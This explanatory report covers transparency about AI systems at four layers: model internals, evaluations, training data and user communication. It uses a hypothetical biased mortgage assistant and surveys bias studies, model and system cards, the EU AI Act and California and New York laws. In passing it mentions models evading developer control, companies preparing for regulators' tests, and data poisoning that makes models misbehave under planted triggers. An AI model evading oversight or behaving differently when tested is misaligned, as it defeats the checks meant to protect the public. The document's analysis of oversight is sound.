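# Layers of transparency in AI systems: model internals, evaluations, training data and what users are told

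## The four layers and whom each informs

Transparency in artificial intelligence (AI) means giving people information about an AI system that they can use to judge it, rely on it or challenge it. *Users are the North Star for AI Transparency* (Mei, Saxon and colleagues, 2023) surveyed uses of the term and found that researchers, companies and regulators mean different things by it, including openness about the training data, how the system works or the reasons for a single output. Developers can be open about four separate layers: how a model works inside, how it performed in tests, what data it was trained on, and what its users are told about it.

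A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, its weights, and a fixed design, its architecture, for combining those numbers with an input text to produce an output. During training, a program sets the weights by running through enormous amounts of text, having the model predict each next fragment, and adjusting the weights a little each time to make the right fragment more likely. Developers then train the model further to follow instructions and avoid harmful answers. Nobody writes the resulting rules by hand, so even the developer cannot simply look up why the model turned down a loan application. Evaluation means testing the model by giving it chosen inputs and scoring its outputs.

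### A faulty credit assistant

Suppose a lender builds a credit assistant from a general-purpose model. The assistant reads mortgage applications, recommends approval or denial, and drafts the reasons that the applicant receives. It recommends denial more often for applicants from some neighbourhoods than for applicants from elsewhere who have the same income, debts and loan. Nobody at the lender intended this or has noticed it.

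A real dispute shows how many layers such a fault can involve. In July 2025 the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office settled with the student-loan company Earnest, which used algorithmic models (not language models) to decide on loans. In *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, the office alleged that Earnest had failed to test its models for unequal effects on different groups, and objected to what Earnest had trained them on. In the settlement document, the office also objected to an input variable, the Cohort Default Rate, which tracks how often a college's former students default, and alleged that denial notices were inaccurate and vague. Earnest denied the allegations and any breach of the law, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Massachusetts AG reaches settlement with student loan company Earnest Operations LLC* (2025).

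| Layer | What it covers | What it could show about the credit assistant | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model internals | Architecture, size, weights, computations | Whether the model carries a signal of race that can move its decisions | An auditor with the weights and the skill to read them |
| Evaluations | How someone tested the model, and the results | Whether matched applicants get different decisions or reasons | The lender before launch; a regulator or auditor afterwards |
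| Training data | Which data, from where, on what terms, how processed | Where a link between neighbourhood and credit risk may have come from | The lender and researchers; authors who want to know if the developer used their texts |
| User communication | What applicants hear | That AI took part, and why the lender said no | The applicant, who can correct an error or contest the decision |

### What each layer could reveal

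Testing gives the most direct evidence of the fault. In *Hidden in the Reasons*, Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) ran 8,373 real mortgage applications from mostly minority neighbourhoods through each model twice, once as filed and once with only the neighbourhood changed, to a mostly White one of similar relative income in the same metropolitan area. Llama-3.1-8B denied 54.7% of the applications from Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, but 34.0% of the same applications when the neighbourhood was mostly White. Mistral-7B denied both versions at almost the same rate, but where it denied both, it gave more reasons for the Hispanic-neighbourhood version (3.47 against 2.56 on average, again in New York) and cited the catch-all reason "Other" in 51.3% of cases against 7.7%. A lender that compared only approval rates would have missed this difference. The four models tested were small, and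 the files held no credit scores, which may have made the neighbourhood count for more than it would in practice.

Results like these depend heavily on the test. Vohra and Ravikiran, in *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026), used applications for jobs, loans and medical triage that differed only by name, and none of their 36 planned comparisons showed a difference that survived statistical correction. Whether they asked the model to rate applicants or to rank them mattered about as much as demographics did. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites that result alongside one from Tonneau and colleagues, who found across 14.8 million prompts that the size and even the direction of a bias can change with the cue used to signal a group. Some faults also belong to one narrow task that a general test of bias is unlikely to cover. When *MortarBench* (2026)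 asked seven models which deposits on a bank statement might come from abroad, the models flagged transfers from English personal names in 15.7% of cases and transfers from non-English names far more often.

Knowledge of model internals can reveal what tests of outputs miss. Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, gave Google's Gemma-3-12B 1,500 pairs of invented mortgage applications that differed only in whether the name was typically Black or typically White. Approval rates were nearly equal, at 27.13% and 27.27%. Because Google publishes the model's weights, the researchers could also record its internal activity. The average difference in activity between paired applications grew through successive stages of the computation and almost vanished at the last stage. Adding a magnified copy of that difference midway through the computation turned nearly all of 32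 approved applications with White names into denials. Differences taken between names of the same race had much less effect.

It is harder to say how much this should worry the lender. The model contains a signal that can change its decisions, but the signal did not change them under the ordinary prompt, and the researchers had to amplify it up to 40 times. The effect ran in the opposite direction in a second model and produced no reliable reversals in a third, Llama-3.1-8B. That third model had the largest gap in the neighbourhood test, but it treated both groups alike with names as the cue and credit scores in the file. An evaluation report could truthfully state either of these results.

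Training-data documentation can help researchers trace where the fault came from. Agarwal and colleagues found that the extra reasons the models gave for minority neighbourhoods were mostly not ones the real lender had given for that applicant, which counts against the guess that the models had absorbed lenders' old habits. A good record of the data would help a researcher decide where else to look, though it would not by itself prove a cause. The record also matters, however the assistant behaves, to a journalist who wants to know whether the developer trained on her articles and on what terms, because she can't learn that from denial rates.

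An applicant sees only their own letter, not the pattern across decisions. Regulation B, a US credit rule, requires that letter to give specific, principal reasons, and "Other" gives the applicant nothing to fix or dispute. But applicants know their own finances, so they can catch errors that an auditor comparing approval rates might never see. For example, Llama-Open-Finance-8B, a model adapted for finance, often cited credit history as a reason for denial although the files contained no credit history. An applicant with a clean credit record would notice that error immediately.

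### Datasheets, model cards and system cards

Developers put most of this information into a few standard kinds of document. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) introduced the datasheet, an idea borrowed from electronics, where even a simple component comes with a sheet of its characteristics and test results. A dataset's creators answer questions about why they made it, what it contains, whether the people in it consented and which uses to avoid. Datasheets are mainly for people who build and use datasets, but also for policymakers and the people whose data is included. When the researchers tested the questions, product teams tended to skip the legal and ethical ones if they were grouped together, so the researchers spread them through the form. They also made clear that a datasheet does not prove what a dataset contains.

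In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) extended the idea from data to trained models. Their model card is a one- or two-page document that states what the model is for and breaks down its test results by group and by combinations of groups, such as older men. Its intended readers include people affected by the model, who might use the card to seek a remedy. Such a card for the credit assistant would show the fault if someone had tested for it. They asked for less information about training data, accepting basic details where the data was proprietary. They also conceded that a card is only as reliable as the person who writes it.

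Model cards suit general-purpose models poorly. *EvalCards* (2025) points out that the original guidance predates these models and has no dedicated place for safety tests. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 cards on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Over 90% covered architecture and test metrics, but over 80% had nothing on interpretability, meaning how far people can understand the model's inner workings. *Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej, 2025) found that developers stress capability and reliability but neglect explainability, user autonomy and fairness.

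System cards were developed because a product can combine several models with other software and human decisions, so a card for each model does not describe what the product does. In February 2022, Meta's *System Cards, a new resource for understanding how AI systems work* (2022) presented a prototype for Instagram's ranking of posts. *Eval Factsheets* (2025) credits an academic version to Gursoy and Kakadiaris in the same year. In the case of the credit assistant, the lender writes the instructions, so the developer of the underlying model could not report how they affect decisions. When Agarwal and colleagues told Llama-3.1-8B to ignore neighbourhood, its average gap in denials fell from 12.0 to 5.6 percentage points. A general instruction to be fair and obey the law against credit discrimination widened the gap in another model, Qwen2.5-7B, from 4.1 to 6.8 points.

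The term "system card" has since changed meaning. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* drew on both model cards and system cards, and the leading developers now use the term mainly for an evaluation report. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 is about 210 pages long, nearly all of it about tests. Part of one page covers training data, naming broad categories such as public web pages and synthetic data, and about four pages analyze model internals. The section on bias covers politics, elections and a question-answering benchmark, so a lender would still have to run its own mortgage tests.

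### Explanations and open weights

An explanation accounts for one decision. In *Transparency in Generative AI Systems*, a Google-funded guide for managers, Smith and Luka (2026) treat explainability as one part of transparency, separate from interpretability and from openness about how developers built a system. A lender can publish excellent test results without knowing why the assistant refused a particular person. It can also send a false explanation. Mei and colleagues warn that the reasons a model generates may not match its decision, and the remarks about credit history when the files contained none are a good reason to take that warning seriously.

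A developer that releases a model with open weights lets anyone download it, run it and inspect its computations (white-box access). With a closed model, outsiders can only send queries and read replies (black-box access). Tripathy and Buckmann could not have done their internal analysis without the weights. But open weights do not come with a list of the training texts, and they do not help an applicant who has received a refusal letter.

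### Four channels

Whether a developer has disclosed something depends on the audience, which may be the public, a regulator, companies building on the model, or users and the people a decision affects. European Union law provides for disclosure to all of these audiences, according to the training text *Transparency towards Stakeholders*. Regulators can demand documentation, and in some cases datasets and source code, but must keep confidential material secret. Companies that build on a general-purpose model should get its architecture, its number of parameters, and the type and origin of its training data. A person affected by a decision, such as an applicant, needs an explanation an ordinary person can follow, which source code would not provide.

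So a regulator may hold a complete file on the credit assistant while the journalist and the applicant know nothing. Limiting disclosure can make sense because too much detail can help attackers, as Meta notes, and can also help competitors. Even published documents may reach few people. In a 2026 survey reported by Smith and Luka, only 32% of end users had ever opened a model card. End users wanted sources, privacy information and signs of how confident the system was, while developers and policymakers put more weight on training data and independent audits.

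### Two senses of compensation

Few developers give every audience full information at every layer, so the practical question is when information at one layer may be accepted in place of information missing at another. This substitution can be called compensation, a term that has both a legal and an evidential sense.

Legal compensation occurs when a rule waives a duty at one layer because the developer has done something at another. For instance, a statute might exempt developers from some paperwork if they publish their weights. Evidential compensation occurs when someone can learn the same thing in another way. The lender in the example cannot see inside a closed model, but it can use a matched-pair test to find out whether neighbourhood changes the decisions.

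Either can exist without the other. If a law stopped requiring developers to describe the training data for models with open weights, the developer could lawfully say nothing, and the journalist would know no more about her articles than before. An auditor's tests might give the lender all the information it needs about unequal treatment, but the lender would still owe each rejected applicant specific reasons.

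Whether evidence from one layer can make up for gaps in another also depends on the question and who is asking. Testing can show whether an assistant refuses people from some neighbourhoods more often, whatever the developer keeps secret. Someone asking why it refused them needs an account of that decision, and someone asking whether it was trained on their work needs a record of the data or some substitute for it. In an early example, the model-card proposal, Mitchell and colleagues were willing to accept basic figures on how groups were distributed in proprietary training data, together with anything else that hinted at likely biases. That information could help a lender worried about unfair refusals, but it would not help the people who wrote the data.

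## What the law requires at each layer

Most binding disclosure duties for AI developers come from the European Union's AI Act of 2024 and a few American state laws. The AI Act covers all four layers, but most of the detail goes to regulators. Each of the state laws deals mainly with one layer, and they rely more on publication.

The AI Act assigns duties by role, and Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, gives the definitions. A provider develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority for anything other than personal purposes. One company can be both, as when a lender builds a credit assistant and runs it under its own name. The company that trained the underlying model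 is then the provider of a general-purpose model. An American developer that puts a model on the EU market has the same duties as a French one.

Some of the best-known duties do not apply yet. The rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but developers of models already on the market before then have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. In December 2026 an older model can therefore lawfully lack every document described below. The European Commission could not fine model providers until 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026, gave companies more time to meet the rules for high-risk systems, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports.

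### Model internals

Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep a technical file and give it on request to national authorities or to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. *Annex XI* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) lists the file's minimum contents. On model internals, the file must include the architecture, the number of parameters, the main design choices and the reasons for them, what the developer set the model to optimise for, the computing power and time used in training, and the energy consumed.

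Companies that build on the model get its architecture and parameter count, but the European Commission's *Annex XII* omits computing power, energy use and the reasons behind the design, and the public has no right to any of this information.

A voluntary code of practice puts these lists into a form, the European Commission's *Model Documentation Form*. Crosses beside each item show whether it is for the AI Office, national authorities or companies building on the model. Those companies should get their items without asking, but national authorities must request theirs through the AI Office and state the legal basis and purpose. Developers that sign the code also promise to keep the documentation for at least ten years, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

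Neither annex requires developers to report what the model has learned to compute. A developer could complete the file without knowing whether its model carries a signal of race. Tripathy and Buckmann found such a signal in a model only by recording its internal activity.

A regulator can go further by inspecting the model itself. The European Commission's *Article 92* lets the AI Office evaluate a model when the documents it has obtained are not enough to judge whether the provider is complying, or when it is investigating risks from the most capable models. The office may then demand access to the model, including its source code. In July 2026, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* specified that this access can include the weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while it runs. It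 can extend to "all levels of access granted to employees" and beyond.

The Commission can also order the provider to switch off logging that would record what the examiners do. This could be important because a company that can see the tests can prepare for them. If the Commission appoints outside experts, it must consider any contracts they have had with this or any other provider over at least the previous 12 months.

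EU law allows white-box access, but only for a regulator with a particular reason. The American state laws discussed here do not require developers to disclose architecture or parameter counts. California's frontier law mentions weights mainly as something to protect, and requires large developers to describe how they secure unreleased weights.

### Evaluations

The technical file must also include the results of the developer's evaluations, according to the European Commission's *Article 53*. The demands are heavier for models with systemic risk. The Act defines this as a risk specific to highly capable models that could significantly affect the EU market through their reach, or through harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps).

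artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* sets out the extra duties. The provider must evaluate the model with methods that reflect the state of the art, including adversarial tests, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour. It must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay, and protect the model and its hardware against attack. Annex XI adds the evaluation criteria, metrics, results and methods for finding limitations to the file.

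None of these provisions requires the developer to publish an evaluation report. Annex XII does not list evaluation results among what companies building on the model must receive, although the documentation must give them "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model. The lender can therefore insist on the parameter count, which hardly helps it predict unfair refusals, but it would have to rely on that much vaguer phrase to demand the results of a bias test.

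According to the European Commission, the code of practice has chapters on transparency and copyright for all providers of general-purpose models, and a chapter on safety and security for providers of models with systemic risk. Providers that sign the code can use it to show that they comply, while those that do not sign must show it some other way. The code carries less legal weight than a harmonised standard, which is a technical standard that European bodies draw up at the Commission's request. If a provider follows a harmonised standard, the law presumes that it complies with the duties the standard covers.

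California relies on developers to publish information. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026 (Center Forward, 2026). It applies to developers that train a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. The law places the most extensive duties on large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million.

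A large frontier developer must publish and follow a framework that explains how it identifies and reduces catastrophic risks, how it decides whether a risk has crossed a threshold, and how it uses outside evaluators. When it deploys a new frontier model, it must also publish a transparency report that summarizes its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. Smaller frontier developers must publish a much less detailed report on matters such as the model's intended uses, languages and restrictions.

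Some information goes only to the state. Frontier developers must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, and must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Large developers also send the office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally.

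SB 53 lets a developer redact its published documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the full version for five years. Readers should therefore be able to see that something is missing. But the developer decides what to redact, and the statute does not require it to send the full version to an independent reader who could judge whether the redactions were necessary.

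The law also covers a narrow range of risks. The New Republic's *Risk Assessment* quotes its threshold for catastrophic risk as "serious injury to more than 50 people" or $1 billion in damages. The statute also limits the term to particular dangers, such as help with weapons of mass destruction or a model evading its developer's control. A developer could comply without publishing anything about whether its model treats loan applicants equally. The EU's definition of systemic risk is wider because it includes harm to fundamental rights, but only where the risk stems from the model's high-impact capabilities.

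Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, describe SB 53 as a way to gather evidence. They argue that policymakers know too little about frontier risks to write detailed rules, but that waiting could lead to serious harm. The law therefore makes companies design their own precautions and disclose the evidence for them, which government bodies are then supposed to verify. On this view, the disclosures are partly evidence for writing later laws, which may explain why SB 53 leaves so much of the testing up to developers.

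New York and Illinois have followed California. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which applies from 1 January 2027, also requires developers to publish frameworks. It shortens the normal deadline for reporting a safety incident to 72 hours and creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026, requires an independent third party to audit developers' safety practices. Dunne (2026) writes in *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* that no other American jurisdiction requires such audits, and thinks the three states coordinated their laws on purpose.

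*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the think tank CSIS, finds an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks across state bills, including proposals in Michigan and Massachusetts, while the federal government has opposed state regulation of frontier AI. On 24 September 2026, however, two Democratic and two Republican senators announced a federal bill. If Congress passes it, the Federal Trade Commission would enforce disclosure requirements for certain AI companies, according to *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* (Gold, 2026).

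### Training data

Training data is the only subject on which the AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to publish information. Each provider must release a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content used for training, using a template from the AI Office. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) calls the template a "common minimal baseline".

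The template starts with the types of data, such as text or video, and the size of the datasets. The most important part covers sources. According to PYMNTS, a business news outlet, developers must list the publicly available and private datasets they used, including private data they licensed, and disclose any data they took from users of their own products. For material scraped from the web, they must name the top 10% of domains by amount of data collected, or the top 5% if they are a small or medium-sized company.

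Annex XI requires more detail in the technical file, including the number of data points, how the developer obtained, selected, cleaned and filtered them, and what it did to detect unsuitable sources and identifiable biases. Companies building on the model are entitled to know the type and provenance of the data and how it was curated. A regulator investigating the credit assistant could therefore ask how the model's developer looked for biased data, while the lender would be entitled only to the shorter account.

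The journalist who wants to know whether a developer used her articles depends on the public summary. It will list her newspaper's website if the site is among the top tenth of scraped domains. For sites further down, the explanatory notice only recommends what developers should do. Even if the site is listed, she can't tell from the listing which of its articles the developer used.

The duty to adopt a copyright policy also protects copyright holders. EU law lets them reserve their rights against text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections of works. Model providers must have a policy for detecting and respecting those reservations. Article 53 does not require them to publish the policy, so the duty mainly concerns how they behave.

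California's AB 2013, which has applied since 1 January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post a high-level summary of their training datasets. It covers systems released or substantially modified since the start of 2022 if Californians can use them. The twelve categories are:

- the sources or owners of the datasets
- how the datasets serve the system's purpose
- the number of data points, which can be a range or an estimate
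- the types of data points
- whether the data includes material under copyright, trademark or patent, or is entirely in the public domain
- whether the developer bought or licensed the datasets
- whether they include personal information
- whether they include aggregate consumer information
- how the developer cleaned or processed the data, and why
- when the data was collected, and whether collection continues
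- when the developer first used the datasets
- whether the developer used synthetic data

California's list has more headings than the EU template, but the answers are not necessarily more revealing, because several can be a plain yes or no. For instance, a statement that the data includes copyrighted material would be true of almost any large language model and would not help the journalist much. The EU's ranking of domains gives her something she can look up. The California law does require developers to say when they collected the data and first used it, which could help someone reconstruct how a dataset was put together.

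AB 2013 also covers companies that fine-tune (train further on new data) or substantially modify other people's models, according to Morrison Foerster's *Exploring California’s Generative AI Training Data Transparency Act* (2026). A company that fine-tunes an existing model and offers it to the public as a chatbot must therefore publish its own summary. In the EU, such a company becomes the provider of a general-purpose model only in exceptional cases, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains. California exempts systems whose sole purpose is security and integrity or the operation of aircraft, and systems developed for national security or defence that are available only to federal bodies. The AI company xAI has challenged the law in court.

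### The exemption for open-source models

Article 53(2) of the AI Act is the clearest example in these laws of one kind of disclosure making up for less of another. It excuses a developer that publishes enough about a model's internals from some of its paperwork.

To qualify for the exemption, the developer must release the model under a free and open-source licence that allows "access, usage, modification, and distribution", and must publish the parameters, including the weights, together with information on the architecture and on how to use the model. A model with downloadable weights does not qualify if its licence forbids people to modify it or pass it on, or if the release has no usable description of the architecture. The exemption applies to each model separately, so opening one model does not exempt a company's closed models.

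A developer that meets both conditions is exempt from points (a) and (b) of Article 53(1), which require a technical file for authorities and documentation for companies building on the model. Points (c) and (d) still apply, so the developer needs a copyright policy and must publish the training-data summary. It must also cooperate with the authorities.

The exemption waives some documentation that the model's release does not replace. Anyone who downloads the model can see its architecture and count its parameters, and anyone with suitable hardware can test it. Outsiders lose little from the exemption for those items, although they might have liked to see the developer's own results too. But the waived documents also cover the reasons for design choices, the energy used, the way the developer selected its data and its checks for bias. Outsiders can't simply read that information off the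 weights.

The gap between open and closed models is smaller for the public than for regulators and businesses. The journalist gets the same training-data summary for an open model as for a closed one. With an open model, the lender loses its right to information on the data's provenance and curation, and has to rely on the summary and whatever the developer chose to add.

Regulators lose ready-made documentation for open models but keep some of their powers. *Article 91* lets the European Commission request any additional information it needs to assess whether a provider complies, with no exception for open models. However, with two of the main duties removed, the Commission has fewer obligations to check.

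The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk. Their developers must prepare the full file and meet the duties on testing, incidents and security even if they have published all the weights.

Article 2(12) contains a separate exemption for open-source AI systems, as distinct from models. It does not cover high-risk systems or those with transparency duties towards the public under Article 50. If the lender built its assistant from an open model and released the assistant under an open licence, the assistant would still be subject to the high-risk rules once those apply.

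### What users hear

Article 50 deals with chatbots and AI-made content, and has applied since 2 August 2026. Its first rule requires providers of AI systems that interact directly with people to design them so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious. The notice must come by the start of the first interaction. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains that the rule covers a genuine two-way exchange in which the AI itself communicates with the person, and that providers should read the "obvious" exception narrowly.

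Providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text must also mark the output in a machine-detectable form. Systems already on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December to comply. The article, reproduced in Eduverse's *Transparency obligations for certain AI systems*, leaves providers much room, since the marking must be effective and reliable only as far as is technically feasible, given cost and the state of the art. The rule does not cover source code or help with standard editing.

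Deployers must tell people when they are exposed to a system that recognises emotions or sorts people by biometric data. They must label deepfakes in a way that people can see or hear without special tools, so the provider's machine-readable mark is not enough. They must also label AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed its substance (a spell-check does not count) and someone holds editorial responsibility for it.

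Almost none of this helps the rejected loan applicant. The assistant reads a file and drafts a letter without exchanging messages with the applicant, so there is no duty to announce the AI. The text of the letter may need a machine-readable mark, but an applicant reading it on paper would not see it. The labelling rule for text does not apply because the lender has not published the letter. If the lender added a chatbot to answer questions about refusals, the chatbot would have to identify itself as AI, but this would not reveal the assistant that recommended the refusal.

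The rules for high-risk systems come closer to what the applicant and the lender need. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists credit scoring that can deny people a loan as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 13* requires the provider of a high-risk system to give deployers instructions that state its purpose, its tested accuracy and the circumstances that could reduce that accuracy or endanger fundamental rights. Where appropriate, the instructions must also describe the system's performance for particular groups and its training data, and include information that helps explain its output. A lender that bought its credit assistant from a vendor could use these instructions to spot the neighbourhood problem if the vendor had tested for it.

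A different article, which would benefit applicants, requires deployers to tell people when a high-risk system is used in decisions about them, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing. The right to an explanation of an individual decision is separate.

These duties do not apply yet. They start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 13*. If a system is already in use before the rules apply, they cover it only once its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. A private lender that launched its assistant in 2026 and left the design alone might never have to give its applicants a notice under these rules.

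### Fines and enforcement

Under *Article 101* of the EU AI Act, the Commission can fine providers of general-purpose models up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The breach must be intentional or negligent. The same ceiling applies to a provider that ignores a request for documents, refuses access for an evaluation, or supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. When it sets the fine, the Commission must take into account any commitments the provider made under a code of practice.

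National authorities enforce most of the rules on AI systems, including Article 50, with fines up to the same ceiling. The AI Office takes over in some cases, such as when one company provides both the system and its underlying model. The maximum fine for misleading a national authority is lower, at €7.5 million or 1% of turnover, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement*, a guide by the compliance vendor Sorena. Under these system-level rules, the maximum for small companies is the lower of the two amounts.

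American penalties are smaller for a large company. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation of SB 53, but only from large frontier developers. Violations include failing to publish a required document, failing to report an incident and breaking the company's own framework. New York's maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. AB 2013 has no penalty clause, but Morrison Foerster says it might be enforced through California's Unfair Competition Law, under which public prosecutors can seek up to $2,500 per violation. It is unclear how many violations a court would find in a single inadequate web page, so the total may be too small to matter to a large developer.

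| Layer | Law | Who must disclose | To whom | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model internals | AI Act, Article 53, Annexes XI and XII | Providers of general-purpose models, except qualifying open-source ones | Authorities on request; companies building on the model | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| Model internals | AI Act, Article 92 | Providers whose models the AI Office evaluates | The Commission and its experts | €15 million or 3% |
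| Evaluations | AI Act, Articles 53 and 55 | Providers of general-purpose models, with more from those whose models have systemic risk | Authorities, mainly the AI Office | €15 million or 3% |
| Evaluations | California SB 53 | Frontier developers, with more from large ones | The public; Office of Emergency Services for incidents | $1 million per violation, large developers only |
| Evaluations | New York RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Large frontier developers | The public; state oversight office | $1 million, then $3 million |
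| Training data | AI Act, Article 53(1)(d) | All providers of general-purpose models, including open-source ones | The public | €15 million or 3% |
| Training data | California AB 2013 | Developers of generative AI for public use, including those that fine-tune | The public | None of its own; possibly $2,500 per violation under the Unfair Competition Law |
| User communication | AI Act, Article 50 | Providers for chatbot notices and marking; deployers for deepfakes, some published text, emotion recognition and biometric sorting | People who meet the system or its output | €15 million or 3% |
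| User communication | AI Act, Article 13 (from 2 December 2027 for credit scoring) | Providers of high-risk systems | Deployers | €15 million or 3% |
| User communication | AI Act, Article 26 (from 2 December 2027 for credit scoring) | Deployers of high-risk systems | People subject to the decisions | €15 million or 3% |

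## The view that strong evidence at one layer can excuse a gap at another

The AI Act's open-source exemption lets a developer skip some paperwork because it has published its weights. The argument for such rules is that people want information about an AI system for practical purposes, such as avoiding a bad product, correcting a wrong decision or enforcing a right. If they already have enough information to do that, requiring another document takes up the developer's time and may expose some of its secrets without helping anyone. American car-safety rules follow roughly this logic. They set how a car must perform in a crash and mostly leave the design to the manufacturer.

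The argument has some merit. If the lender wants to know before launch whether its credit assistant treats neighbourhoods unequally, a matched-pair test on its own past applications measures this directly, while a list of the websites in the model's training data could at most hint at it. Describing training data also takes up time that a developer could spend on testing, and few people read the documents that already exist.

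xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has made this argument in court against AB 2013, California's training-data law. Its *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) describes reports from people who test models as "far more useful to consumers than raw data". The company publishes model cards with test results, including tests for political bias, and contends that consumers care about how the finished product performs.

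### When the argument works

The substitute has to serve the same purpose as the missing information, reach the people who needed it, and be reliable.

Matching evidence to a purpose is difficult because one document can have many uses. Hattingh (2026), in *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, lists several for a training-data summary. It can show whether a model learned from personal information, where its knowledge may be out of date, and how exposed it is to data poisoning, in which someone plants text in the training data to make the model misbehave in certain circumstances. A test for unequal loan decisions covers none of these. Hattingh also points out that people cannot always name the purpose in advance. For example, an ingredient sometimes turns out to be toxic only after years on the label. This is a problem for the argument from purpose, but on its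 own it would justify publishing almost anything, so it has to be weighed against the drawbacks of disclosure.

Evidence at one layer can make up for a gap at another only if it also reaches the people the gap affects. The lender's test results may satisfy the lender and its regulator, but the rejected applicant never sees them. Sometimes the lender could easily fix this by publishing the results. Hattingh suggests that disclosure to regulators alone might meet part of the public's interest in training data. That might work for a question like data poisoning, which a regulator could investigate on everyone's behalf, but it would not help the journalist find out whether her own articles are in the data.

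Evidence offered in place of a missing layer can depend on that layer for its reliability. A group of AI researchers and advocacy organisations supporting California warned that undisclosed training data can conceal "benchmark contamination", according to MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026). Contamination happens when the training data includes the test questions, or close copies of them, so that the model's score partly reflects memory. If a developer offers a high score on a public test instead of a data record, readers would need that record to check the score. The lender mostly avoids this problem because its old application files were never on the web.

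### Treatments that nobody can explain

The best-known version of the argument comes from medicine. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London argues that doctors have long relied on treatments they could not explain. They prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked, and have used lithium for mood disorders for decades although its mechanism is still uncertain. The justification for both was evidence that patients did better. London adds that explanations have a mixed record in medicine, because theories of how a disease works are often incomplete or wrong. A rule that favoured an explainable system over a more accurate one could therefore harm patients.

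London argues that regulators should confine a system to the specific tasks for which someone has shown it to be accurate and reliable. That condition is easy to state for software that reads one kind of scan, but much harder to apply to a general-purpose model, which a lender can turn into a credit assistant with a page of instructions. Agarwal and colleagues also found that a change of wording can alter a model's decisions, whereas a drug stays the same molecule after its trial.

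Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam go further in *The false hope of current approaches to explainability in artificial intelligence in health care* (2021). They argue that the available methods for explaining a model's individual decisions are too unreliable to reassure a doctor or patient, and that thorough validation, including on patients from outside the original hospital, is a more direct way to establish trust. They criticise heat maps, which colour the parts of an X-ray that most influenced a model. A bright patch over the lung shows that the area influenced the model, but not which feature in it did. The doctor has to guess whether the model responded to a sign of pneumonia or to something irrelevant in the same spot, and will tend to assume that it responded to what a doctor would look for. The authors still think these methods can help developers study a model's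 behaviour across many cases. Their objection applies to current techniques, so better ones could overcome it.

Companies sometimes draw more from the medical comparison than it supports. It is a good reason to use a well-tested model whose internal workings remain obscure, but it gives developers little excuse for secrecy about training data. Nobody was withholding an explanation of how aspirin worked, because nobody had one. A developer does know which datasets it bought, and London's argument gives it no reason to keep quiet about them. Medicine also excuses ignorance of a drug's mechanism, but regulators still demand to know what is in the pill, how the company makes it and what side effects the trials found. Drug trials also get outside review that few AI evaluations receive.

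In the 2019 paper *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions and use interpretable models instead*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin rejects even the narrower conclusion for high-stakes decisions. An interpretable model is one whose whole calculation a person can follow, such as a short list of rules or a points score. Rudin also has a low opinion of explanations added afterwards. An explanation that matched the original model perfectly would be the original model, so any simpler account must be wrong in some cases, and the reader cannot tell which.

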